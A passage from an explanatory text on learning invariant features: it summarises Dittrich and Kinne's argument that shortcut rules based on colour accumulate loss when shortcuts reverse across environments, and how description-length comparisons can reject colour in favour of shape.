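The argument is stronger when the learner cannot tell which environment it is in. If the colours keep reversing without warning, a rule based only on colour keeps making errors, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of predictions. Dittrich and Kinne prove this for an example in which the invariant feature always gives the right answer. They leave a general theorem as an open problem and propose testing the idea in experiments where shortcuts reverse between environments.

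They also warn that a stable relation need not be causal. A mark left by the same camera in every environment could predict the label in all of them, and compression would not favour removing it.

Description length can still help a learner that imposes invariance as a separate requirement. For each abstraction, the learner can compare a code that shares its probabilities across environments with one that fits them separately. For shape, separate fitting always adds bits on average, because it doubles the number of probabilities without improving the forecasts. For colour, separate fitting gives the shorter code once each environment has about 240 digits, and for the pair it does so once each environment has about 680. The learner can then reject colour and the pair, and choose the shortest description among the remaining abstractions.
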